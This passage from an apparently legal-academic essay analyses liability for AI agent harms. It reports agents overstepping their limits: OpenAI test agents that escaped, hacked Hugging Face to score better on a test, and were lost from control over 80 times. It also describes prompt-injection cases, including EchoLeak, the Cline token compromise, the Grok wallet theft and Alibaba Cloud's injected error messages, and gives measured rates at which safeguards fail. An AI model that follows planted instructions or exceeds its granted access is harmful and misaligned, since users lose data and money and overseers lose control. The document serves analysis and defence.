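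But a judge can score well on such a benchmark without diagnosing the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked at 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro and found that the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) likewise identifies the position of the labelled step as the main source of misleading scores.

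The human labels in the original Who&When have problems too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the 58 runs from a hand-built system. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had crashed the planning agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels mostly blame some other agent for these failures. In a lawsuit, that software would belong to the deployer, who does not appear in a list of agents.

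Judges that read transcripts do even worse when compared with replays. Shen and colleagues asked four strong models to mark the first mistake in each of their 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the agent's chances of success fell the most, and about two thirds of the steps they marked made no difference to those chances. A human annotator did little better, since half of the marked steps that were tested made no difference. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a judge that named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

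A court should therefore give little weight to an expert, human or machine, who has only read the log, though reading it can suggest what to test. Canale and Soulis had 13 models each propose one corrected action for each of 62 failed runs, then replayed the runs with the corrections. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points over the placebo, but five of the runs still failed with every model's correction.

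### The same attacks on different models and safeguards

Security tests come closest to what the client needs, because they hold the attacks fixed and vary what the developer or the firm could have done differently. The table uses results from He and colleagues for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second column gives the success rate of the most effective of their four fixed attack types, over 882 cases. With no safeguard, that rate was 33%, close to our invented 30%. The third column gives the result of the probability-of-necessity formula for a firm that had left the safeguard out.

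| Safeguard | Fixed attacks that succeed | Probability that its absence was necessary | Success when the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | – | not reported |
| Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text | 28.3% | 14% | not reported |
| A trained detector of malicious text (PromptGuard) | 19.8% | 40% | not reported |
| A second model that removes suspicious instructions (PromptArmor) | 0.5% | 99% | 29.5% |
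| MELON | 0.2% | 99% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 100% | 6.6% |

On the fixed attacks, a firm would be a factual cause if it left out one of the last three safeguards, but not if it left out one of the first two. A client who accuses a firm of having no protection therefore has to say which protection it should have had.

The results vary just as much by setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (a developer's published test report) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Against an attacker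 that persistent, the probability of necessity would be only 27% for the missing safeguards, but close to 100% for the choice to give the agent a graphical interface.

Newer models resist injection better. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and its card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model is more resistant than its predecessor. But Dziemian (2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed to resist some of them.

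Published averages can't replace a replay, because they pool many messages and tasks, while the client's loss came from one message in one inbox. Wright and Puppe's objection to using a percentage for a class to prove a single event applies fully here. The averages are most useful for choosing the comparison, because they show what a reasonably careful developer or firm could have achieved at the time.

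### What a disclosure duty would cure

The client can't carry out the first step of a replay alone, because the firm has the log and the developer has the model. A developer may also retire a model or alter it, as OpenAI did when it sent retrained versions to every Atlas user, and then even the firm can't reproduce what the agent did that day. A duty to keep each released version for some years, and to let a court's expert run it under supervision, would solve this without making the weights (the numbers that make up the model) public.

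The same duty would help with unexplained variation. In tests by He and colleagues, results changed between runs even with the randomness setting at zero, mainly, they think, because providers send requests to different machines or versions. Shah reports that a model running alone on one machine with a fixed random seed replays exactly. An expert with supervised access could therefore control these conditions, and would need many runs only to account for randomness that was part of the agent at the time of the incident.

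Better logs would help too. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) on which judges did up to 76.5% better when they could see each agent's inputs and context as well as its outputs. But a court can't make the firm disclose what the controller passed to the model if the firm never stored it, so the law would also have to require logging in advance.

Disclosure wouldn't help much with the developer's training. Nobody can rerun months of training for a lawsuit with one choice corrected, and a second run would also differ in other ways. Training that a developer adds at the end is an exception. He and colleagues compared an open model, Llama 3.3, with a version that other researchers had trained further to resist injection. On the fixed attack type in the table above, the further training cut the attack success rate from 22% to 0.8%. If a developer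 kept a copy of its model from before the last stage of training, an expert could test a correction to that stage at a tolerable cost. A claim about the choice of training documents would still depend on comparisons with other companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

### The stranger's second message

The last difficulty is that a replay with a better model keeps the stranger's message the same, whereas a real person who got no contract might have rewritten it and tried again. The but-for test corrects only the defendant's conduct and lets everyone else respond as they would have, so it must account for the stranger's likely response. Because that response never happened, it isn't in any log and no developer can disclose it.

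The last column of the safeguards table suggests how much this can matter. For 61 of the cases, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts per case, described the defence to it, and showed it what the defence had blocked. MELON, which had stopped almost every fixed attack, failed in 82% of these cases. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security for this reason, and gives the share of attacks that carry over from one model to another as 15% to 50%.

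Persistence alone also helps an attacker. If each message independently has a 2% chance of making the better model leak, the chance that it has leaked after 35 messages is 51%, and the original model would almost certainly have leaked too. The probability that the original model was necessary then falls to 49%, and the developer is no longer a factual cause. Real attempts are less independent. If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the success rate of the first attempt implies that the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, but the attackers took about 200. So 35 is probably too low, though an attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer messages.

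Whether this applies depends on who the stranger was. Someone who sends the same text to ten thousand addresses doesn't notice that one firm's agent ignored it, so the plain replay is right in that case. Someone who wanted this client's contract might have kept trying for weeks. The firm's mail server may show whether the sender wrote once or many times, and whether the message named the client.

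English courts have sometimes had to consider what an outsider would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company's loss depended on whether the other side in a negotiation would have agreed to better terms. The Court of Appeal held that the company need only show a substantial chance of this, and that the size of the chance would affect the damages. The client might argue that the chance that the stranger would have given up should be treated the same way, but this would be a new use of the rule.

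An expert can often avoid guessing what the stranger would have done by measuring the leak rate under the safer alternative in two ways. Replaying the original message gives a low estimate. Testing with an attacker who has 200 attempts and full knowledge of the defence gives a high one, since few real strangers have either. If even the high estimate is less than half the actual rate, the defendant was a cause whatever the stranger would have done. For AttriGuard the two estimates are 0% and 6.6%, compared with 33% with no safeguard, so the probability of necessity is at least 80%. For MELON they are 0.2% and 82%, so the answer depends entirely on what the stranger would have done.

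## Whether prompt injection was foreseeable

Replays may show that an approval step would have stopped the agent from forwarding the contract, but they can't show whether the firm should have expected a stranger to plant an instruction in its mail. If the firm had no reason to expect that, it has a much stronger argument that the stranger's crime superseded its own mistake. Nobody could have predicted the exact message, but security specialists had warned for years about messages of that kind, so whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it.

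### How to describe the event

Courts have had the same difficulty with ordinary accidents. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat, but the Court of Appeal still ruled for it, because the council could have foreseen children falling through the planks but not this kind of accident. The House of Lords reversed that decision, describing the foreseeable risk more broadly as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, which covered the accident.

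*Doughty v Turner* (1964) reached the opposite result. A factory worker let a cover slip into a bath of extremely hot liquid. Anyone could have foreseen a splash, but the splash hurt nobody. A minute or two later the cover reacted to the heat in a way that nobody then knew was possible, and the liquid erupted over another worker. The Court of Appeal held that the eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash, so the employer was not liable.

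The firm would prefer *Doughty*. It could argue that its agent mistakenly sending mail to the wrong people was foreseeable, like the splash, but that the planted instruction was unforeseeable, like the eruption. However, the eruption was unforeseeable because nobody knew about the chemical reaction, whereas plenty of people knew about prompt injection.

The firm could instead describe the event very narrowly, as the arrival of this particular message. But David C remarks that there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack", so an injector can always write something new. If each new wording counted as a new kind of event, no prompt injection would ever be foreseeable, even after a thousand leaks. A very broad description also fails. "Somebody will misuse a computer" covers every crime that involves one, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

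One way to choose between these is to look at the precaution the careless party omitted. An approval step stops the contract whatever the message says, so the wording is irrelevant to the firm's mistake. If the client complains that the developer did nothing to train its model against planted instructions, it is enough that the developer knew people plant them. If the complaint is that the developer failed to train against one particular disguise, the client has to show that a careful developer would have known about that disguise, or found it, by then.

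English law may also require more than foreseeability when the later act is deliberate. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), where young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht, Lord Reid thought that such an act must have been "very likely to happen" for the earlier wrongdoer to remain liable. The earlier cost calculation used an invented 10% chance each year that the firm would receive a message like the stranger's, which makes one unlikely in any single year but more likely than not over seven. A developer with 1,000 such customers, however, should expect about 100 of these messages a year, and about 30 leaks if none of the customers has an approval step. On this test the developer is in a worse position than the firm, although it is further removed from the crime. It doesn't know which customer will suffer, but negligence law rarely requires a defendant to know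 who the victim will be.

### What people knew, and when

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C. In June 2025 security researchers published a flaw called EchoLeak, which would have let a single email make Microsoft's office assistant leak company data. So by then a case similar to the forwarded contract had been made public.

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post in which David C tells organisations to manage prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have taken precautions. He compares it with SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010 before better defaults made it rare. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally good fix, and advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

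Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that its browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. Fortune (2025) reported that the company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, and acknowledged that the agent "expands the security threat surface". Fortune gave the example of an agent that shares its user's emails.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the third edition, published on 4 August 2026, as they had in both earlier editions. According to SC Media, sensitive information disclosure ranks second and excessive agency, which covers giving a system more power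 than it should have, ranks third. The forwarded contract involves all three risks.

The table shows what each description of the event implies for a leak in late 2026.

| Description of the event | When it became public | Developer | Firm | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody plants text that a language model obeys | 2022 | Foreseeable | Probably foreseeable | Probably not foreseeable |
| An email makes an office agent leak confidential documents | June 2025 | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable only with a warning |
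| This message makes this agent forward this contract | When it happened | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable |

The columns differ because the legal test is what a reasonable person in each role would have known. The firm has a weak excuse if it objects that the National Cyber Security Centre wrote for security professionals and that it employs none. A business that lets software send its clients' papers to outsiders could have asked one, and David C writes that whoever owns the risk needs to know about it. The employee, an office worker, can hardly be expected to understand prompt injection if experienced web programmers misunderstand it, as David C has found. The firm could change that by passing on OpenAI's advice about narrow requests, but doing so would show that the firm itself knew about the danger.

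The date of the leak also matters. A firm that suffered the same loss in early 2023 could reasonably have said that only specialists had heard of prompt injection, though the developer would have struggled to say so even then.

### A known risk that nobody can remove

The developer may accept that the harm was foreseeable and argue that the same warnings clear it of blame. If the National Cyber Security Centre and the leading companies all think that nobody can eliminate prompt injection, then even a careful developer's model would sometimes have followed injected instructions.

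Nobody can stop every planted instruction, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have stopped this one or made such leaks much rarer, since the measured success rates of these attacks differ a great deal between models and safeguards. Because of the warnings, the client can't prove carelessness merely by pointing to the leak, which helps the developer somewhat. OpenAI's post supports both sides, because it shows that the company knew about the risk and was training its model against it.

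A developer that can't remove a danger can still warn customers about it or ship its agent with approval switched on. If it does neither, the lack of a solution counts against it, because its customers need the warning even more.

The argument is weaker still for the firm, because once it knows that no model is completely safe, it can't rely on the model alone. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams is useful here. Nobody expects to end fraud, but businesses still ask for a second signature on large payments, and a business that dropped this check could not excuse itself because fraud is an unsolved problem.

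The firm's better argument is that few incidents have been recorded, as Infosecurity Magazine mentions alongside the OWASP ranking. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement rather than a count of losses, and people can foresee an event while reasonably thinking it too rare to worry about. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, since players had hit balls that far only about six times in thirty years.

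But the cost of the precaution also counts. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), engineers let oil spill from a ship into Sydney Harbour, where it later caught fire. The Privy Council thought the risk of fire had been small, but found the ship's operators liable because their engineers should have recognised it and could have stopped the spill at no cost. By our invented figures, checking only the attachments that go to outsiders would cost the firm 250 euros a year, so its case is much closer to the oil spill than to the cricket ball.

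If courts treat a developer's warnings as proof that it foresaw the harm, developers might say less about their models' weaknesses. This seems a modest problem for prompt injection, because official bodies have published the same warning and a developer that stayed silent would still be expected to know about the risk. It would also lose its best argument against a customer, which is that the customer ignored its warning.

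### Four injections

What each party knew beforehand is often easier to establish in real incidents than in the invented case. EchoLeak is the mildest of the four. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its fix in May. Microsoft rated the flaw critical (SecurityWeek, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*) but said that nobody had exploited it (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*), so any division of responsibility is hypothetical. Microsoft built and ran the assistant, its customers supplied the documents the assistant could read, and the prompt author would have contributed nothing unusual, since the attack didn't depend on what users did.

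EchoLeak's discoverers called it the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products. Both descriptions can be true, but a defendant would quote the first and a claimant the second. Willison also names three conditions that make such attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A firm can check its own agent for these conditions before anyone attacks it. The mail agent meets all three, so Willison's description is more useful for deciding what the firm should have done.

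Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, had a much more specific warning. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), on 21 December 2025 it set up an automated process in which Anthropic's model Claude could run commands and read problem reports that any GitHub user could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger on 1 January. Cline did nothing about it until Khan went public on 9 February, then removed the process within half an hour. But it deleted the wrong access token while replacing its credentials, and on 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's tool, which installed an unrelated program on users' computers.

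The program was harmless, and Cline withdrew the altered version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads and a claim that the attacker got the token through prompt injection. Cline's own account implies that prompt injection was the method but doesn't state it outright.

Cline writes that the individual techniques were not new "but the combination is", which would help it if foreseeability were read narrowly. But Khan had described the danger to Cline 47 days before the altered release, so the novelty is no defence for that period. Misuse of the token was even easier to foresee, because by then Cline knew that the token was exposed. Anthropic, as the developer, had no such notice of Cline's setup. It could foresee only that some customers would give its model too much power while letting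 it read strangers' text.

In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth about $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. A service called Bankr had set up the wallet, but whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money in it. Bankr's agent makes transfers when users ask for them in posts on X. The attacker got Grok to post a reply that Bankr's agent treated as an order to pay. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to stop one model from passing instructions to another, and that Bankr lost this safeguard when it rewrote the agent.

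This is very clear evidence of foreseeability, because Bankr had foreseen the particular route the attacker took and had already taken a precaution against it. Foreseeability is harder to establish for xAI. It could expect people to trick Grok into posting strange things, but Bankr created a wallet for every account that dealt with it, and Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

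CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* lists, for each step, a control that would have changed the outcome, from checks on what Grok publishes to limits on what Bankr's agent can spend. By that account, both companies' omissions were but-for causes of the loss, and the companies differ in what they could have foreseen. Bankr says about 80% of the money came back, although a group representing the token's holders says the attacker offered to return it only after people had identified him.

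The injector in the fourth case was an established company, the large Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud. In December 2026 it admitted that its command-line tool had returned error messages telling users' AI agents to hand over details of the user's computer and the agents' own instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. A programmer noticed the messages and didn't comply, and there is no evidence that any agent sent the data.

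Few deployers would have predicted that a major supplier would do this, so a narrow reading of foreseeability would excuse a firm whose agent complied. On the broader reading, the firm should have known that any text its agent retrieves may contain instructions, and it would be liable if it had let the agent send such details anywhere without a check. The broader reading is somewhat harsh on a firm that carefully screened strangers' mail and trusted its own supplier's software. That concern should be addressed under breach, where a court can ask how much checking of a trusted source was reasonable.

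### Two incidents without an injector

Nobody had planted instructions for the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026. The developer, the people who ran the agent and the cloud platform had all contributed, but none of them can argue that a criminal's act was a superseding cause. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, but only over whether people should expect an agent to use whatever power it can reach. An access token that didn't allow deletion would have protected the database from a planted instruction just as well as from the agent's own mistake.

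In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills when hundreds of agents running on them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this days later, from Hugging Face. According to a complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the agents were trying to get data that would help them score better in the test. OpenAI developed and deployed the agents and wrote their task, so there is little responsibility to divide, although a flaw in another company's software also contributed.

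Whether the use of that flaw was foreseeable depends on how it is described. OpenAI could say that it didn't know about the flaw and couldn't have foreseen its agents using it. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models can find vulnerabilities nobody knew about and that OpenAI was well aware how unpredictably they behave. If that is right, a careful tester should have expected the models to find unknown flaws in other companies' products. The same reasoning applies to the other company, since software makers know that people will exploit their mistakes, even if few of them expected an AI under test to do it.

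The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Earlier escapes would be the strongest support for that claim. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that figure doesn't show how many of the escapes came before July. An attack on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, took place in May but became public only after the July attack, so it supports the claim only if OpenAI knew about it in time or should have. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed such signs in the weeks before the July attack.

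### The lawsuits

Both known suits over the Hugging Face attack are in San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first on 29 September 2026. It relies on California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes that law as covering anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system or "cause[s] [it] to be accessed". LASST also cites the state's ban on the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It seeks an order against further unauthorised access but no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. According to CNBC, as relayed by Constantin, the suit appears to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

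Foreseeability may not be enough for LASST, because the computer crime law requires knowledge. That is probably why LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. A company can have good reason to expect an attack without knowing that one is under way, and the ban on blaming the AI doesn't establish that the company knew.

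California filed its own suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. This repeats the developer's argument about unsolved risks and has the same weakness. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI had good reason to expect it. The comparison may still help to show what reasonable care looked like in July 2026.

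Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling on causation in either case. If a court rules, it won't have to divide a loss between several wrongdoers, because neither plaintiff is asking for compensation or has sued anyone outside OpenAI. Neither case involves a planted instruction.

The injection incidents have produced no reported judgment either. That isn't very surprising, since EchoLeak had no known victims, the altered Cline release did no lasting damage and most of Bankr's money came back. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. A client who lost 100,000 euros to a stranger who vanished would have a much stronger reason to sue than anyone in these four incidents, and would probably be the first to ask a court to settle the level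 of generality.

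## Whether causal contribution comes in degrees

Suppose a court finds that the firm and the developer should both have expected a planted instruction, and that the carelessness of each contributed to the leak. It still has to divide the 100,000 euros. American law relies on the strength of each causal connection, which assumes that causation comes in degrees, as does everyday talk of the "main" cause of an accident. Wright rejects this assumption, arguing that a condition "either was or was not a cause" (quoted in Kaiserman 2016, *Cause and Context*).

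### Counting sufficient sets

In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Braham and van Hees accept the NESS test and try to derive degrees of causation from it. They agree with Wright that, within a single set of sufficient conditions, no necessary condition is more of a cause than another. If a motion needs 51 votes and passes with the support of one member who has 35 votes and another who has 20, the first is no more of a cause than the second, because the motion needed both. But an act can be necessary in several sufficient sets. They measure its degree of contribution by counting those sets and dividing by the sum of the counts for all the acts.

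In the earlier case of two strangers, either message was enough to make the agent forward the contract. If we simplify by treating the model and the employee's request as fixed, three sets of factors are sufficient for the leak: the missing approval step with the first message, with the second, or with both. The missing step is necessary in all three sets, while each message is necessary only in the set without the other. That makes five instances of necessity, so the firm gets 3/5 for the missing step and each stranger gets 1/5. In the original story, with one stranger and ignoring chance, there is only one sufficient set, and each of the four contributors gets a quarter.

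A party's share depends on how one counts acts. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a company dumps two toxins in a river, another company dumps a third, and the fish die only because all three are present. They give the first company 2/3. By the same method, if the firm had also carelessly let the agent read every client's files, and the leak depended on that too, the firm's share would rise from 1/4 to 2/5. The developer's lawyer would therefore describe the firm's carelessness as many small omissions, while the firm's lawyer would call it one decision about how to set up the agent.

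### How close a cause came to being enough

Kaiserman thinks both sides are partly right. On this view, causing is all or nothing, but several causes can contribute unequally to one causing. Similarly, if Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but if she has longer arms, she contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by the probability of the harm given that cause, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes.

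Suppose the agent forwards the contract exactly when the model, the request, the missing approval step and the planted message are all present, and that each is present on half of all days, independently of the others. The probability of a leak given any one of them is 12.5%, so if shares are proportional to these probabilities, each gets a quarter. Now suppose planted messages arrive on only one day in ten. The probability of a leak given the message is still 12.5%, but given any one of the other three it falls to 2.5%. The message's share rises to 62.5%, and the others get 12.5% each.

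This measure gives rarer contributions larger shares. That seems right for a forest fire, where lightning looks like more of a cause than the oxygen that is always there, but wrong for carelessness. If every firm left out the approval step, this firm's share would fall from 12.5% to 6.7%, so it would pay less because its competitors were just as careless. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) concede in *Causal Contribution in War* that a person's degree of contribution depends on circumstances outside their own act and may not match intuitions about liability.

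Kaiserman argues that a wrongdoer should owe only the share of the loss that matches its contribution. That rule would abolish joint and several liability.

### The case against degrees

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that causal contribution only appears to come in degrees. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio's summary of the article, uses the example of a bean dish. Black beans are the main ingredient, but red ones would have done as well. Cilantro is a small ingredient, but no other herb would give the same taste. The beans contributed more if we measure how close each ingredient came to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro contributed more if we measure how close each came to being necessary. Both measures are reasonable, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between them or combine them.

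The mail case has the same problem. If planted messages arrive one day in ten, the thief contributed five times as much as the firm, measured by sufficiency. In the earlier invented replays, the thief's message scores 100% on necessity and the missing approval step scores 97%. A judge who wanted the firm to pay little would choose sufficiency.

*It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, a reply to Sartorio, gives the example of Clement, who gets drunk on moonshine and light beer. It is hard to deny that the moonshine was more of a cause than the beer. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) give a general answer to such examples in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. When one factory's waste pollutes a lake more than another's, we can say that it caused more pollution without saying that it was more of a cause of the pollution.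 Similarly, we can say that the moonshine put more alcohol into Clement's blood without saying that it was more of a cause of his getting drunk.

This works only when the harm has parts, and the forwarding has none. For harms without parts, Baron and colleagues suggest using some other quantity that does come in degrees, such as a probability, without calling it a degree of causation. They also list at least seven rival measures, which give very different results. On one, which they attribute to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, a cause contributes more the closer it is in time to its effect. In the mail case the developer trained the model, then the firm set up the agent, then the stranger wrote, and the employee typed the request last, so the employee would be the greatest cause.

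Those who think causal contribution comes in degrees can reply that different measures may be useful for different purposes, just as one city can be larger than another by area but smaller by population. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but a court has to assign a single number to each party.

### The two assassins

Degrees of causation matter partly because blame seems to depend on them. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein starts from the plausible principle that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution. She compares two murders. In one, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot a victim whom either bullet would have killed. In the other, the victim is so hardy that only both bullets together are fatal. Is each assassin more responsible in the first case or in the second?

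Someone who thinks causes produce their effects will say the first, since each bullet did enough to kill. Those who think causes make a difference to what happens will say the second, since either assassin could have saved the hardy victim by not shooting. Bernstein concludes that the principle is indeterminate and that no leading theory of causation supplies the degrees it needs. On either answer, each assassin's share depends on what a stranger does and how hardy the victim is, which Bernstein calls "proportionality luck". Likewise, a thief who writes to the firm's agent would be more or less responsible depending on whether another thief happened to write that day.

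### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a measure that answers Bernstein's question in favour of the second murder. The measure builds on the Halpern–Pearl definition of cause and gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, the outcome already depends on each supporter's vote, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

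The assassins therefore get 1/2 each if one bullet was enough and 1 each if it took two. In the case of the two strangers, each thief gets 1/2, because the other's message would have to be removed before their own became critical. The careless firm gets 1, twice as much as either thief, because its omission was already critical.

In the original story with a single stranger, all four contributors get a degree of 1, provided that any single correction would have prevented the leak. At the invented rates, this is true of two thirds of leaks. These equal degrees don't help divide the 100,000 euros, and the measure isn't meant for that. Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. They also concede that it gives the same degree to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred majority voters in a 100–99 election, though the majority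 voters may feel that they share the responsibility with others.

They suggest weighting the contributions as one remedy. This is easy in their example, where two people overload a porch with 900 and 100 pounds of garbage, but an approval step and a training run have no common unit.

Chockler and Halpern also define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible beforehand, weighted by probability. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live round, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

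This does separate the parties in the mail case. If the thief expected the message to work 30% of the time, the thief's blame is 0.30. The firm should have expected a 10% chance each year of receiving such a message, and leaving out the approval step raised the risk from that message by 29 percentage points, so its blame is about 0.029. The developer's blame is about 0.028 for this customer. An employee who had no idea that an email could mislead the agent has no blame. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shares are 84% for the thief, about 8% for each company, and zero for the employee.

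Most people would find that more sensible than four equal scores. But the differences come from what each party knew or should have known, which is closer to fault than to causation. The figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of period. Over ten years, the firm's blame would be about 0.25 instead of 0.029.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game, which Chockler and Halpern mention as a possible refinement of their own measure. Applied to the mail case, the method starts with everyone taking the safer course: there is no planted message, the request is narrow, the model is the more resistant one, and the firm requires approval. The leak rate is then zero. The contributors switch to their actual conduct one at a time, in some order, and each is credited with the resulting rise in the rate.

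Suppose the order is developer, stranger, firm, employee. The first two switches leave the leak rate at zero, because the approval step and the narrower request together prevent every leak. Removing the approval step raises the rate to 10%, so the firm gets 10 points. The broad request then raises it to 30%, so the employee gets 20. In the reverse order, the employee would get nothing. The Shapley value removes this arbitrariness by averaging each party's contribution over all 24 possible orders.

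The calculation is short because the invented rate stays at zero until three of the four contributions are in place, so each contributor earns points only when it comes third or last. It comes last in 6 orders and third in 2 orders for each of the other three contributors that could come last.

| Contributor | Points when last (6 orders) | Points when third (6 orders) | Total | Average over 24 orders | Share of the 30 points |
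|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 6 × 30 = 180 | 2 × (10 + 2 + 1) = 26 | 206 | 8.58 | 28.6% |
| Firm | 6 × 29 = 174 | 2 × (10 + 2 + 0) = 24 | 198 | 8.25 | 27.5% |
| Developer | 6 × 28 = 168 | 2 × (10 + 1 + 0) = 22 | 190 | 7.92 | 26.4% |
| Employee | 6 × 20 = 120 | 2 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 6 | 126 | 5.25 | 17.5% |

The shares add up to 100%, and anyone whose conduct never affects the rate gets no share, both of which are attractive in a method for dividing a loss. But no court would accept the result. The thief, who stole the contract on purpose, gets about the same share as each of two companies that were merely careless, and the employee, who may have broken no duty, owes 17,500 euros.

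Braham and van Hees object to the method's additivity assumption, that a player's value in two games combined is the sum of its values in each. They see no reason to expect this of causes, because combining two situations creates a different causal structure. This is a good objection to using the method on a single event, but a weaker one to using it on rates, since the expected loss from two kinds of leak is the sum of the two expected losses.

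But rates describe what tends to happen. The table divides up the 30% risk that the agent would forward the contract, whereas the client lost money because the agent actually forwarded it. Baron and colleagues accept degrees of causation for general causes, such as smoking and obesity as causes of heart disease, and deny them only for particular events. On their view, the Shapley shares could help an insurer decide how much to charge for each kind of carelessness, but a court could not use them to determine how much of this leak each party caused.

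The measures also give different results on the same facts. The next table returns to the case of two strangers, with the model and the request held fixed. It scales the Chockler–Halpern degrees to add up to 100%.

| Measure | Firm | Each stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 50% | 25% |
| Braham and van Hees | 60% | 20% |
| Shapley value | 66.7% | 16.7% |

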